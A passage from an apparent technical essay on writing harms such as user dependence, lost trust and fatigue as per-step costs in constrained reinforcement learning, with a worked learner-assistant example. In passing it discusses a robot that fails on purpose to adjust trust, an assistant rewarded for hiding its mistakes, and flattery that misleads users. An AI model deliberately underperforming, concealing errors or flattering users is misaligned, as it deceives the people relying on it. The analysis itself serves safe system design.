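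The reason to measure harm by the final level of trust is that some of the loss may be lasting. *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) reports that people who had seen an automated system make errors typically regained less trust afterwards than they had built up at first. A patient who leaves a clinic's service distrustful may also distrust the next one.

Low trust isn't always a harm, whichever measure the designer picks. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) describes a robot that inferred its human partner's trust and planned around it. The robot sometimes adjusted that trust by failing on purpose, and the team did better over the long term than if the robot had only maximised trust. So h should measure how far trust falls short of what the system deserves, because a limit on all distrust would reward an assistant for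 hiding its mistakes.

The case for using the final level is strongest for dependence. If a course has a fixed end and the learner then sits an exam alone, the learner's ability on that day matters most. The first-ten schedule is by far the best of the three here. It also resembles ordinary teaching, in which help is generous at first and then tapers off.

Suppose nobody knows when the service will end, and the assistant is equally likely to disappear after any of the 30 sessions. The expected level when it disappears is then the summed level divided by 30, which is 3.10 for the first-ten schedule, 2.27 for the every-third schedule and 1.38 for the last-ten schedule. This reverses the ranking, partly because the assistant has done few or no tasks for a learner on the last-ten schedule who loses it early. A company that might withdraw its product without notice therefore has a reason to limit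 the summed level, even if it cares only about how people cope afterwards.

Some versions of Becker and Murphy's model also suggest a reason to limit the peak of dependence. They have an unstable point, below which a person drifts towards giving up the habit and above which they consume more and more. If dependence on an assistant works like this, a brief high level could push a learner past that point, and later coaching might not undo it. The learner's equation has no such point, because its dependence always fades once the tasks stop.

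Evidence can settle some of this, such as how fast dependence fades or whether there is a point of no return. But it takes a value judgement to decide whether a bad week is worse than a mildly bad year, or whether a learner's experience during the course matters as much as the exam at the end. A training algorithm can calculate all four quantities from the same history and minimise any of them, but someone has to choose which one. The people affected may disagree about that choice, since a school sees the exam results while the learner lives through all 30 sessions.

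A designer who doesn't want to choose can set several limits at once. If the final level must be at most 1 and the peak at most 4, no schedule with ten tasks satisfies both limits, so the assistant has to coach more and earn less. Somebody still has to decide whether the extra protection is worth it.

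## Whether a harm can be written as a sum of per-step costs

A budget on the number of tasks done for the learner requires no record of the past, but limits on the final, peak or summed level of dependence all require the state to include a harm level.

### The condition

For a given description of the state, a harm can be written as an undiscounted sum of per-step costs exactly when it is linear in the number of times each state-action pair occurs over a whole history. If n(s, a) is that number and c(s, a) is the per-step cost, the total cost is Σ c(s, a) n(s, a), which is linear in the counts. Conversely, if a harm equals Σ w(s, a) n(s, a) for some fixed weights w, setting the per-step cost to w(s, a) reproduces it.

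Whether a harm can be written as a sum of per-step costs depends on what the state includes. The original learner example has one state and two actions, so an additive harm can only be a fixed amount per task plus a fixed amount per coaching session. If the state also includes the session number, a task in session 3 and a task in session 30 are different state-action pairs and can have different costs. The final level of dependence is then additive under the earlier rule that a tenth of the dependence fades each session. A task in session t adds 0.9³⁰⁻ᵗ to the final level, which is about 0.05 for session 1 and 1 for session 30. The peak level still isn't additive, because whether a task raises the peak depends on what happened in the other sessions.

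### Two tests

The condition gives two tests for additivity. In the reordering test, two histories contain the same state-action pairs in a different order, and an additive harm must be equal for both. In the doubling test, one history contains every pair twice as often as the other, and an additive harm must be twice as large for that history. A harm that fails either test isn't additive for that state description.

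An assistant might interrupt a reviewer 40 times and leave her alone for 40 periods of equal length, with the interruptions either all in a row or alternating with the quiet periods. If the harm is the working time she loses, and each interruption takes the same time, the order makes no difference and doubling the interruptions doubles the harm. But the order probably matters if the harm is how tired she is at the end. It is also doubtful that twice as many interruptions would make her twice as tired, since a reviewer who already approves everything unread may not get much worse.

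Lost trust probably fails both tests. Suppose an assistant gives 19 good answers and one bad one. In models like Lee and Moray's, where trust after each trial depends on trust before it, the user's final level of trust depends on whether the bad answer came first or last. Lost trust fails the doubling test because trust can't fall below zero. If one error lowers a user's trust by 30 points on a scale of 100, four errors can't lower it by 120. Any harm with a maximum fails the doubling test for the same reason, although a sum may still be a good approximation when the errors are few and small.

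The final level of dependence fails both tests when the state doesn't include the session number. In the reordering test, the same ten tasks left the learner at 0.79, 3.53 or 6.51, depending on the order. The doubling test replaces ten tasks followed by 20 coaching sessions with 20 tasks followed by 40 coaching sessions. An additive harm would rise from 0.79 to 1.58, but the final level falls to 0.13 because the dependence has longer to fade. A school could run the reordering test on real learners by randomly assigning them to get their ten finished tasks early or late and then testing everyone without the assistant.

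Passing both tests doesn't prove that a harm is additive. Suppose a learner's harm is the number of essays the assistant writes or the number of maths problems it solves, whichever is larger. The order doesn't matter, and doubling both numbers doubles the harm. But ten essays cause 10 units of harm, ten maths problems cause 10 units, and all twenty together cause only 10. A complete check would test, for every pair of histories, whether the harm of the two combined equals the sum of their separate harms.

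### The argument that every harm is additive

The tests seem to rule out a cumulative budget for much of what people mean by fatigue, distrust or dependence. But there is a general argument that every harm is additive once the state is rich enough. It has four premises:

1. At every moment the person has a definite harm level, h.
2. The designer can put h in the state.
3. The probabilities of the next harm level depend only on the current state, including h, and the action.
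4. The cost of a step can be the change in the harm level, hₜ₊₁ − hₜ.

The total cost over T steps is then

(h₁ − h₀) + (h₂ − h₁) + … + (h_T − h_T₋₁) = h_T − h₀

Every level between the first and the last cancels in this telescoping sum. A budget of d on the total limits how much worse off the person may be at the end than at the start. Premise 3 is needed because c(s, a) can depend only on the state and action. When chance affects the next level, the designer sets c(s, a) to the average change, which premise 3 makes a function of the state and action.

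In the learner's case, a task costs 1 − 0.1h and a coaching session costs −0.1h, where h is the level before the task or session. The first task costs 1 because the level starts at 0. At a level of 5, another task costs 0.5 and a coaching session costs −0.5. If all ten tasks come first, the task costs add up to 6.51 and the coaching costs add up to −5.72, which leaves a final level of 0.79.

The same method works for quantities other than a final level. Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to any function of the rewards in an episode. Each step's new reward is the change in the function's value at that step. The state has to include a summary of the past for calculating this change. For an average, the summary is the running total and the number of steps so far. For a maximum, it is the highest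 value so far, which Zhao and colleagues also used to limit the peak.

Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *AETDICE*, use the same construction for functions of the accumulated rewards, and note that the extra variable is redundant when the function is linear. This agrees with the condition on counts, under which only a nonlinear harm needs a record of the past.

Bowling and colleagues give the most general version of the argument. They assume that someone's preferences over histories are consistent enough to assign every history a utility, and define the reward for a step as the change in utility when that step is added. The reward hypothesis is then trivially true. The same argument applies to harm, because any harm that has a value for every history can be written as a sum of per-step costs for some definition of the state.

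### What the argument takes for granted

The first difficulty is that the assistant has to know the harm level. In the original example it only had to count the tasks it had done, but it can't see how dependent the learner is. Vamplew and Foale (2026) point out in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* that, unlike an ordinary policy, a policy that depends on accumulated reward still needs the reward signal after training.

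In one example, an agent has two objectives and wants the lower of the two totals to be as high as possible. The first step gives 4 points to one objective at random. At the second step, the agent chooses which objective gets 4 more. If it can see the first result, it always finishes with 4 on each. If it relies on a learned estimate of the average, it records 2 on each whatever happened, chooses wrongly half the time, and its lower total averages 2. An agent that expects to rely on the estimate should choose a different first action, which guarantees 3 on each.

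An assistant that relies on the average learner's dependence can make the same kind of mistake. It would treat two learners alike if each had had ten tasks done for them, even if only one of them could work alone. Vamplew and Foale recommend training the policy on the estimated signal it will have in use when the true signal won't be available. So a designer who measures dependence carefully in a study, but deploys the assistant without those measurements, should train it on the rougher estimates.

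Tracking the dependence level also makes the state much larger. A count of tasks over 30 sessions can take only 31 values, while the dependence level can take 2³⁰, more than a billion, because each schedule leads to a different level under the 0.9 rule. Nägele and colleagues note that storing the full history always works but makes the state grow with every step, although they found short summaries for all the functions they studied. Kim and colleagues add that the enlarged state is generally continuous even when the original had finitely many values, which makes solving directly for the best policy impractical.

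Learning with a larger state also takes more data. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) considers rewards that depend on history and adds a small automaton to the state to track that history. If an algorithm treats every combination of the original state and the automaton's state as unrelated, it can't apply what it learns about one to another, even when the environment behaves identically in both. Similarly, an assistant might have to learn separately how students at each level of dependence respond to the same explanation.

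The designer could instead count the entire final harm as a cost at the last step. The total is the same, but the algorithm then has to determine which earlier steps caused the harm. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) describes this problem for a method that adds accumulated reward to the state to improve the worst outcomes. Kim and colleagues prefer step-by-step changes partly because these give the algorithm more frequent feedback.

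Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, avoid enlarging the state by changing how the algorithm combines rewards. For example, the maximum of a sequence is the larger of its first entry and the maximum of the rest, so an algorithm can calculate it one step at a time, much as it calculates a sum. The same approach works for the minimum, the mean and the variance. Their method maximises one combined quantity, but under a harm budget the algorithm must maximise one quantity while limiting another. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues showed that a limit on the peak can leave a duality gap when the state does not record the peak so far.

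Charging for changes also makes some costs negative. If every cost is zero or more, the running total never falls, so a history that goes over budget stays over. With negative costs, a learner can go far over budget halfway through the course and still finish within it, so the budget gives no protection in the middle of the course. On the schedule with all ten tasks first, the running total reaches 6.51 in session 10, but the course still meets a budget of 1.

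The refunds are necessary if the budget is supposed to limit the final level of dependence. If every negative cost were set to zero, the total would count only the increases in dependence. It would be 6.51 whether the ten tasks come first or last, and 8.07 when the assistant does every third task. The every-third schedule would look worst, although its dependence never exceeds 3.53. The refunds don't let the assistant gain by creating dependence and then removing it, because without discounting the costs and refunds cancel.

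The most serious objection is that the argument does not show how harm behaves. Telescoping works equally well whether dependence fades in a week or never fades, because only the model of h specifies how dependence changes. If the designer wrongly assumes that each task adds 1 unit and nothing ever fades, the sum of changes is just the number of tasks, and the constraint is the same as the original budget. Premise 1 can also fail, because a learner may depend on the assistant for essays but not for maths, and no single number captures both.

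In *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999) call a value function time-separable if it combines the rewards and costs from each step by a fixed rule, such as a sum or a product. Their example is an office robot that mustn't leave mail in the mailroom for more than ten minutes. If the state only records whether there is mail, no such rule can express the goal. If it also records how long the mail has been there, the goal becomes separable, but there are more states and the robot's actions are harder to describe. They conclude that separability is a property of the representation. So we can't say whether dependence is additive until we specify the state.

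Training on an exact objective can fail to improve results on new data. Nägele and colleagues trained agents to trade stock indices using the Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return by its variability. Agents trained on the exact ratio averaged 13.33 in the training years, while agents trained on the usual per-step approximation averaged 10.51. In later test years, the averages were 0.51 and 0.53, with no significant difference. Nägele and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the agents had learned patterns specific to the training years. An agent trained on an exact harm objective for one group of learners could likewise overfit to that group and do no better with the next.

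### What discounting does

The cancellation in the telescoping sum depends on counting every step equally. With a discount factor γ below 1, the terms no longer cancel. Over an infinite horizon with bounded h, the total becomes

Σ γᵗ (hₜ₊₁ − hₜ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) Σ γᵗ hₜ − h₀

where the sum on the left starts at t = 0 and the sum on the right starts at t = 1. To derive this, collect the two terms that contain each level. The level hₜ appears once with weight γᵗ⁻¹, when the person reaches it, and once with weight −γᵗ, when the person leaves it. The difference between these weights is γᵗ(1 − γ)/γ.

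These weights are positive and add up to 1, so the discounted total is a weighted average of the later harm levels, minus the starting level. It measures how much time the person spends in harm, with the early sessions counting most. A designer who uses the change in harm as the per-step cost, intending to limit the final level, therefore limits something closer to the summed level.

Using γhₜ₊₁ − hₜ as the per-step cost restores the cancellation. When these costs are multiplied by γᵗ and added up over T steps, the total is γᵀh_T − h₀. Over an infinite horizon, γᵀh_T shrinks to zero if h is bounded, so the total is −h₀ for every policy. Since no policy can change the starting level h₀, the constraint has no effect on what the assistant does.

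The table compares three learners who all start at zero, with γ = 0.95.

| Learner's dependence | Total change, undiscounted | Total change, discounted | Total with γhₜ₊₁ − hₜ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises to 5 in session 1 and stays there | 5 | 5.00 | 0 |
| Rises to 5 in session 1, returns to 0 in session 11 | 0 | 2.01 | 0 |
| Rises to 5 in session 101 and stays there | 5 | 0.03 | 0 |

With a budget of 1, the undiscounted total allows only the learner who recovers. The discounted total rejects that learner and allows the one who becomes permanently dependent in session 101. The last formula allows all three.

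Ng, Harada and Russell introduced γhₜ₊₁ − hₜ for rewards in 1999, with any function of the state, called a potential, in place of h. They wanted to know which changes to a reward leave the optimal policy the same, as Abel, Dabney and colleagues recount in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). Designers use such terms to give an agent hints during training without changing what it should ultimately do. In a harm budget, the same property makes the constraint useless. Someone who knows the formula from reward design could easily copy it into a cost signal by mistake.

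If the horizon is finite, the formula counts some of the harm but understates it. With γ = 0.95 and 30 sessions, the final level has a weight of about 0.21, so the 6.51 units left by the last-ten schedule count as 1.40. Zhao and colleagues avoid the problem by discounting the reward but not the increases in the peak. A designer who wants to limit the final level should do the same.

Averaging cost over an endless relationship doesn't help either, because the average change per session is (h_T − h₀)/T, which goes to zero for any bounded harm. The designer would have to use the harm level itself as the cost at each step. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) does add a telescoping term to the reward in this setting, but the term is the change in a penalty on the running record of the constraint, not the change in a bounded harm level. The telescoping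 helps to bound the total violation.

### Tasks and harms that per-step signals cannot express

The condition on counts is closely related to research on which goals a Markov reward can express. A Markov reward depends only on the latest step, as c(s, a) does. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so any limit on what a sum of rewards can represent also applies to a sum of costs.

Abel and colleagues define a task in several ways. One is as a set of acceptable policies, for which they look for a reward that makes exactly those policies optimal. One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose a different action in each state. No Markov reward expresses this task, because any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes it optimal to choose the same action in both states. "Always move in the same direction" on a grid has the same problem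 if the state is only the agent's position.

A harm can have this structure too. Suppose an essay has a planning stage and a writing stage, and the assistant can do either stage or coach the learner through it. The learner loses 1 unit of skill if the assistant does both stages, and otherwise loses nothing. For any per-step cost,

cost(both) + cost(neither) = cost(planning only) + cost(writing only)

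because the two sides contain the same actions in the same states. The actual harms are 1 + 0 on the left and 0 + 0 on the right, so no per-step cost matches them. Adding a note to the state of who did the planning fixes this, since the assistant can then pay for writing only if it also did the planning.

Abel and colleagues also provide algorithms that either find a suitable reward or show that none exists. The algorithms calculate the expected visits to each state under the relevant policies and solve a linear programme. The researchers tested randomly generated tasks in small environments. In nearly all cases, some tasks had no reward that could express them, and the share that did fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. A designer with harm estimates for several policies could use a similar linear programme to check whether any cost signal fits all the estimates.

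Bowling and colleagues give the exact conditions under which a Markov reward can represent a person's preferences. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, such as transitivity, which rules out cyclical preferences. The fifth is about time. In the undiscounted case, it requires that if two histories are equally likely and one of them will get an extra step at the beginning, the person doesn't care which one gets it. Suppose the harm is dependence, and a learner is equally likely to use the assistant heavily or hardly at all. One extra finished task will come before one of these futures. Anyone who thinks the extra task would do more damage before heavy use violates this axiom, so no per-step cost on the original state can represent their view.

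Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study three kinds of goal:

- Multi-objective goals combine several rewards. A single Markov reward can rank all policies correctly only if the goal is a weighted sum of the separate rewards. Maximising one reward while keeping another above a threshold doesn't qualify, except in trivial cases.
- Risk-sensitive goals penalise uncertainty. An investor might value the logarithm of total profit, so that large gains count for less. For discount factors of at least 0.5, no per-step reward has a total that equals the logarithm of another reward's total. The only possible changes are to multiply the total by a constant and to add a constant.
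- Modal goals depend on what could happen as well as on what does. Their example is that an agent should always be able to return to its starting state, whether or not it ever goes back. A designer who knows the environment can write a suitable reward for it, but no ordinary reward works in every environment.

Skalse and Abate explain why the result on risk is compatible with the telescoping argument, which can turn any function of a total into a sum. Their theorem covers all possible sequences of states and actions for a fixed state description. In a tree-shaped environment, where each state can be reached in only one way, the state already contains the history, so a per-step reward can produce any function of the total. Adding the harm level to the state records part of that history.

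Modal goals are especially relevant to dependence. If the assistant never fails, a learner who could work alone and one who couldn't may have identical records. They differ in what would happen without the assistant. A designer can try to include the learner's ability to work alone in the state, but may have to withdraw the assistant occasionally to measure it.

### What the budget adds

These results are mostly about rewards that have to rank policies or make the right ones optimal. A harm budget is easier to design because the total cost only has to fall on the correct side of a limit. In the essay example, the designer can assign a cost of 1 to each stage the assistant does and set a budget of 1. This measures harm incorrectly, since doing one stage has a cost of 1 but does no harm. But if the assistant doesn't randomise, the budget allows every harmless policy and blocks the harmful one.

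The same reasoning applies to some harms that fail the doubling test. Suppose the harm equals the square of the number of tasks. For one learner, limiting this harm to 100 is the same as limiting the number of tasks to 10, and the number of tasks is additive. The designer only needs to know how many tasks correspond to the maximum acceptable harm.

Both solutions can fail when the budget applies to an average. If an assistant does both essay stages half the time and neither stage the other half, its average cost is 1, which is within budget, but half the essays cause harm. With the squared harm, the assistant could do 20 tasks for half the learners and none for the others. The average number of tasks would be 10, but the average harm would be 200.

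A budget on an average can also violate the axiom of independence, as Bowling and colleagues show for constrained problems. Under this axiom, mixing two options with the same third option shouldn't change which one is better. The learner's original example, with its budget of 10 tasks, violates it. A policy of 10 tasks earns 22 and meets the budget, while a policy of 12 tasks earns 22.8 but breaks it, so the first policy is better. If a coin toss decides whether the assistant follows the chosen policy or only coaches, the average number of tasks falls to 5 for the first policy and 6 for the second. Both now meet the budget, and the second is better because it earns 20.4 on average instead of 20. The policy of 12 tasks becomes acceptable only because the assistant does no tasks for some other learner, or for the same learner on a different toss.

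## Harms that saturate or have a threshold

Suppose for now that a harm depends only on how many exposures a person has had, such as tasks done for the learner, and that it doesn't fade. Let H(N) be the harm from N exposures, from 0 for none to 1 for the most possible. A fixed cost per exposure then measures this harm exactly only if the graph of H(N) is a straight line through zero.

Three other shapes are plausible:

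- In a saturating harm, each further exposure adds less than the one before. With H(N) = 1 − exp(−N/5), the first exposure adds 0.181, the tenth adds 0.030 and the twentieth adds 0.004.
- A threshold harm is slight until exposure passes some point and then large. In the simplest version, H is 0 below 15 exposures and 1 from the fifteenth on.
- An S-shaped harm starts slowly, rises steeply and levels off, like a threshold with blurred edges. An example is H(N) = 1/(1 + exp(−(N − 15)/2)).

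Suppose the designer sets a fixed cost per exposure that gives the right total harm at 20 exposures. For the saturating harm, this cost is 0.049, which is about a quarter of the harm from the first exposure and 12 times the harm from the twentieth. The assistant has too little reason to avoid the first few tasks and too much reason to avoid the later ones. For the threshold harm, the fixed cost is 0.05. After 14 tasks, a learner has a recorded harm of 0.70 but no actual harm. The fifteenth task does all the damage but has the same cost as the others. For the S-shaped harm, the fixed cost is too high for the early and late exposures and too low for those in the middle.

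*Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2022) models people who stop an agent, such as a passenger who takes over from a self-driving car. Each action adds a cost that the agent can't see, and the probability that the person intervenes at each step is an S-shaped function of the accumulated cost. The agent can learn the costs from when people do and don't intervene. This is hardest where the curve is flat, because one more costly action hardly changes the probability. A designer would therefore learn least about the cost of a single exposure from users who have had very few or very many.

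### Twenty exposures and two users

Suppose two users receive 20 exposures in total, with either 10 going to each or all 20 going to one. The table shows their combined harm in each case.

| Harm to each user | 10 and 10 | 20 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, 1 per exposure | 20 | 20 |
| Saturating | 1.73 | 0.98 |
| Threshold at 15 | 0 | 1 |
| S-shaped | 0.15 | 0.92 |

A linear cost gives both splits the same total. The uneven split does less total harm than the even one under the saturating curve, and more under the other two curves.

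Jensen's inequality explains the difference. The average harm is at most the harm at the average number of exposures if the curve is concave (it flattens as it rises), and at least that much if the curve is convex (it steepens). Both splits average 10 exposures per user. On the saturating curve, the even split produces a harm of 0.865 for each user, and any uneven split with the same average produces less harm on average.

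The threshold curve is neither concave nor convex overall. The even split is better here because 10 exposures do no harm. With 40 exposures, putting them all on one user is better, because 20 each would harm both users and 40 on one would harm only that user. So to recommend spreading out a harm that has a threshold, the designer has to know whether an equal share would stay below the threshold.

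A limit on average exposure would not distinguish between the splits, just as it did not for the squared harm. De Santi, Prajapat and Krause (2024) warn more generally in *Global Reinforcement Learning* that a policy chosen for its average behaviour can perform arbitrarily badly over a limited number of interactions.

Under saturation, the uneven split has the lower total harm but may still be unfair. Compared with the even split, it increases the first user's harm by 0.12 and spares the second user 0.86. Someone who only adds up harm would accept that trade, but someone who gives priority to the worst-off person would reject it, because that person's harm rises from 0.86 to 0.98. Whoever is already badly harmed also has the lowest marginal harm, perhaps only because they have little left to lose, so an algorithm that minimises the total keeps choosing the same person to harm.

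### Turning a curve into per-step costs

Several alternatives improve on the fixed cost. In the table, N is the number of exposures before the current one, and actions that aren't exposures have no cost.

| Repair | Cost of the next exposure | What the state needs |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal cost | H(N + 1) − H(N) | N |
| One-off cost D at a threshold k | D if N + 1 = k, otherwise 0 | N, up to k |
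| Piecewise-linear curve | The slope of the segment from N to N + 1 | N, up to the last change of slope |
| Several budgets | For each level kⱼ, 1 if N ≥ kⱼ, otherwise 0 | N, up to the highest level |
| Limit δ on the probability of crossing | 1 if N + 1 = k, otherwise 0, with a budget of δ | N, up to k |

All of these harms require a count of past exposures. *SCPO* (2023) gives an example with ten steps and a cost limit of 5, in which an agent that can't see its running total has to guess when it has reached the limit. *Sauté RL* (2022) stores the remaining budget instead, which gives the policy its distance from a violation as an input. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that adding a running total of real-valued costs to the state would create infinitely many states. A count of whole exposures avoids this problem.

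Marginal costs form a telescoping sum, so they add up to exactly the total harm for a harm curve of any shape. This no longer holds if the count of exposures is wrong, for example because the learner also uses a second assistant, or if the exposures aren't interchangeable.

For the saturating curve, one method avoids counting exposures. Each exposure multiplies the unharmed share, 1 − H, by exp(−1/5), or about 0.82. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) treats such a product as a survival probability and also weights the reward by it. Past exposures then scale all future rewards equally, so they don't affect which action is best. An assistant whose reward doesn't shrink this way still needs the count, because its next task does less harm after nine tasks than after none. The method also can't replace a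 limit on total exposure, because the survival probability can stay fixed while the total cost grows without bound, as Milosevic and colleagues show.

The one-off cost models the harm exactly if the threshold is sharp and known. But it gives a learning algorithm no signal during the first 14 tasks, and the assistant no reason to hold back after the fifteenth. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) provides a reason to hold back by subtracting the entire accumulated cost from the reward when the total passes the limit, and then each later cost as it occurs. With a limit of 14 tasks and a penalty weight of 1, the penalty would be 15 for the fifteenth task and 1 for each later task. This suits a harm that keeps growing after the threshold.

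A piecewise-linear curve needs fewer measurements, since the designer estimates the harm at a few points and connects them with straight lines. The curve can be very inaccurate near a threshold. If the threshold is at 15 tasks and the designer measures harm only at 10 and 20, the curve gives a harm of 0.4 for a learner with 14 tasks, who is unharmed, and 0.6 for one with 16, who is fully harmed. For a saturating harm, the straight lines run below the true curve. Measurements at 0 and 5 tasks would give 0.25 for a learner with two tasks, whose true harm is 0.33.

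Separate budgets can limit how far people go past each of several levels. The uneven split has ten exposures above the level of 10, an average of five per user, so a budget of one per user would rule it out but still allow the even split. *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes* (Haskell and Jain, 2012) goes further and compares the whole distribution of rewards with a reference distribution. The resulting constraints are still linear in the visit counts, so a linear programme can find the best policy. This approach works poorly if the harm saturates early, because most of the damage occurs before the higher levels apply. Each level also needs its own justified limit, and there may be no policy that meets them all.

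A CMDP can limit the probability of crossing a threshold by assigning a cost of 1 to the first crossing and 0 to everything else, because the expected total cost then equals that probability. If the relevant quantity can fall back below the threshold, the state must also record whether the person has crossed before, so that only the first crossing is counted. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) uses such a record to turn a limit on probability into a limit on a sum of costs.

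*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a cumulative cost that can be computed without recording the first crossing. Over 30 sessions, each session in an unsafe state would have a cost of 1 − δ/30 and each safe one a cost of −δ/30, and the expected total must not exceed zero. This limits the expected number of unsafe sessions to δ, so the probability of having any is also at most δ. The condition is sufficient but can be very strict, because a learner who reaches the threshold in session 15 and stays past it is counted 16 times. With δ = 0.1, at most 0.6% of learners could cross that early, whereas a direct limit on the probability would allow 10%.

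Even the exact version has an unattractive solution. When at most 10% of learners may cross the threshold, the assistant earns the most reward by doing all 30 tasks for 10% of learners and 14 tasks for each of the others. The limit doesn't restrict what happens to learners who cross the threshold, and a guarantee for each individual would need a different constraint.

### Straight-line upper bounds

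A designer who can't keep a count may have to use a fixed cost, which is still safe if the straight line it produces is never below the harm curve. Any policy whose average cost is within the limit then has an average harm within the limit too. Some reward is lost because the line overstates the harm.

A limit of 0.865 on the average harm per learner equals the harm done by ten tasks on the saturating curve. One safe line assigns every task the harm of the first, 0.181. *Submodular Optimization with Submodular Cover and Submodular Knapsack Constraints* (Iyer and Bilmes, 2013) also uses bounds that touch the true cost function at a chosen point. The tangent at ten tasks, 0.594 + 0.027N, is such a bound, and keeping its average within 0.865 means doing at most ten tasks on average. So the learner's original budget already keeps a saturating harm within the limit, however the assistant distributes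 the tasks.

For the threshold at 15, suppose the limit on the average harm is 0.1. The best safe line assigns a harm of 1/15 to each task, and the guarantee it gives is Markov's inequality.

| Harm and constraint | Average tasks per learner | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Saturating, exact curve | 26.0 | 28.4 |
| Saturating, tangent at ten tasks | 10 | 22 |
| Saturating, 0.181 per task | 4.8 | 19.9 |
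| Threshold, exact curve | 15.6 | 24.2 |
| Threshold, 1/15 per task | 1.5 | 18.6 |

Some of the lost reward may not be worth having, because to reach 28.4 the assistant does every task for about 87% of learners and only coaches the rest. If it must do the same number of tasks for every learner, the exact saturating curve allows ten, as the tangent does, so the tangent loses no reward. With a threshold, doing 14 tasks for every learner would harm nobody and earn 23.6, but no straight-line bound allows it.

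### Exposures that differ

Counting exposures is enough only if they are alike. After an assistant has written one essay for a learner, writing a second may add little to the learner's dependence, while solving a first maths problem may add more. Submodular functions describe diminishing effects of this kind. A function of a set of exposures is submodular if adding an exposure to a set never increases the total by more than adding the same exposure to a subset of it.

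Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues (2023), in *Submodular Reinforcement Learning*, introduced submodular functions as rewards. In one example, a drone surveying gorilla nests gains less information from a place if it has already covered the neighbouring ones. Adding the history to the state again multiplies the number of states. With only ten kinds of task, a record of which kinds the assistant has done has 1,024 possible values. Prajapat and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best reward in every such problem. Their algorithm credits each action with its marginal gain, the reward counterpart of a marginal cost.

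De Santi and colleagues instead replace the curved reward with an additive one that matches it on the current path, solve the ordinary problem, and repeat. How well one round works depends on the curvature. To compute it, divide each item's marginal effect when added last by its effect alone, and subtract the smallest of these ratios from 1. The saturating harm has a curvature of 0.55 over five tasks and 0.997 over 30, so a fixed cost is a much better approximation for light users than for heavy ones.

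Their additive rewards underestimate the true reward, which is cautious for something the agent wants. The same construction would understate a harm, so the designer needs upper bounds like those of Iyer and Bilmes. Saturation is also a more serious obstacle in a cost than in a benefit. Iyer and Bilmes study how to maximise one submodular function while keeping another within a budget, without any sequence of states, and their guarantees worsen much more with the curvature of the cost than with that of the benefit.

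There is still little work to draw on. *Scalable Submodular Policy Optimization via Pruned Submodularity Graph* (2025) says that submodular rewards have received very little attention in reinforcement learning. Two later papers extend these rewards to several agents. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Reward* (2026) considers diminishing returns among simultaneous actions, and *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards* (2026) considers them over whole histories. All three papers study rewards rather than harms that must stay within a budget.

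### When nobody knows the threshold

Different learners probably have different thresholds, and the assistant won't know them in advance. Let F(N) be the probability that a learner's threshold is at most N. The expected harm after N tasks is then F(N), and the marginal cost of the next task is F(N + 1) − F(N). If the threshold is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 30, each of the first 30 tasks has a marginal cost of 1/30. A fixed cost per task then matches the average harm over those tasks, although it is wrong for each individual learner, whose harm occurs all at once. If most thresholds lie near 15, the average harm follows an S-shaped curve.

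Sometimes the crossing of a threshold is visible, as when a user unsubscribes. Johari and Schmit (2018) show in *Learning with Abandonment* that if each user has a fixed limit on intensity, such as emails per week, then starting low and raising the level for users who stay is no better than the best constant level. Users whose limit is below the starting level leave either way, and if raising the level is worthwhile for those who stay, starting at the higher level is at least as good. The best policy is a constant level x that maximises r(x)(1 − F(x)), where r(x) is the reward per period and F(x) is the share of users whose limit is below x.

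That policy protects the platform's reward, not the users. If the reward equals x and the limits are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best level is 0.5, which drives away half the users. The result also doesn't carry over to a threshold on a running count, because even a steady rate of use eventually crosses it. If those thresholds are spread evenly from 1 to 30, the chance that the next task does the harm rises from 1/30 at first to 1/16 after 14 tasks without harm, so a learner who has come through more tasks unharmed has more reason for caution.

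*Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) considers an uncertain limit on the total itself and compares a pessimistic limit with an optimistic one. If the learner's threshold lies somewhere between 12 and 18, the pessimistic choice is 11 tasks and the optimistic choice is 17, and their rewards differ by 2.4. Experiments can narrow the range. In one of two simulated settings in *Thresholding Bandit for Dose-ranging* (2017), knowing that the response only rises with the dose greatly reduced the number of trials needed to locate a threshold.

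### When more intense behaviour does less harm

That shortcut assumes that more is always worse. For some behaviours, the harm may rise with intensity and then fall. Mild flattery might mislead a user who would dismiss heavy flattery. Suppose the harm per session is 4x(1 − x) for an intensity x between 0 and 1, which peaks at 1 when x is 0.5 and is zero at both ends. The lowest rate per unit of intensity that never understates the harm of mild behaviour is 4, but that rate assigns a harm of 4 to the most intense behaviour, which causes none.

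In this case the state needs no extra variable, because the harm depends on each action's intensity and not on how many actions came before. The designer can use 4x(1 − x) as the cost signal. The curve is hard to find, however, since a test at two intensities could easily miss the peak. A designer who assumes that harm rises steadily with intensity might respond to complaints by reducing the intensity from 0.9 to 0.6, which would increase the harm from 0.36 to 0.96.

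## Harms that recover

Tired people rest, and a learner who has leaned on an assistant can get back into practice. In a recovering harm, the harm level falls when exposure stops. The learner's dependence already follows the simplest model of this kind, with ρ = 0.9:

hₜ = ρhₜ₋₁ + xₜ

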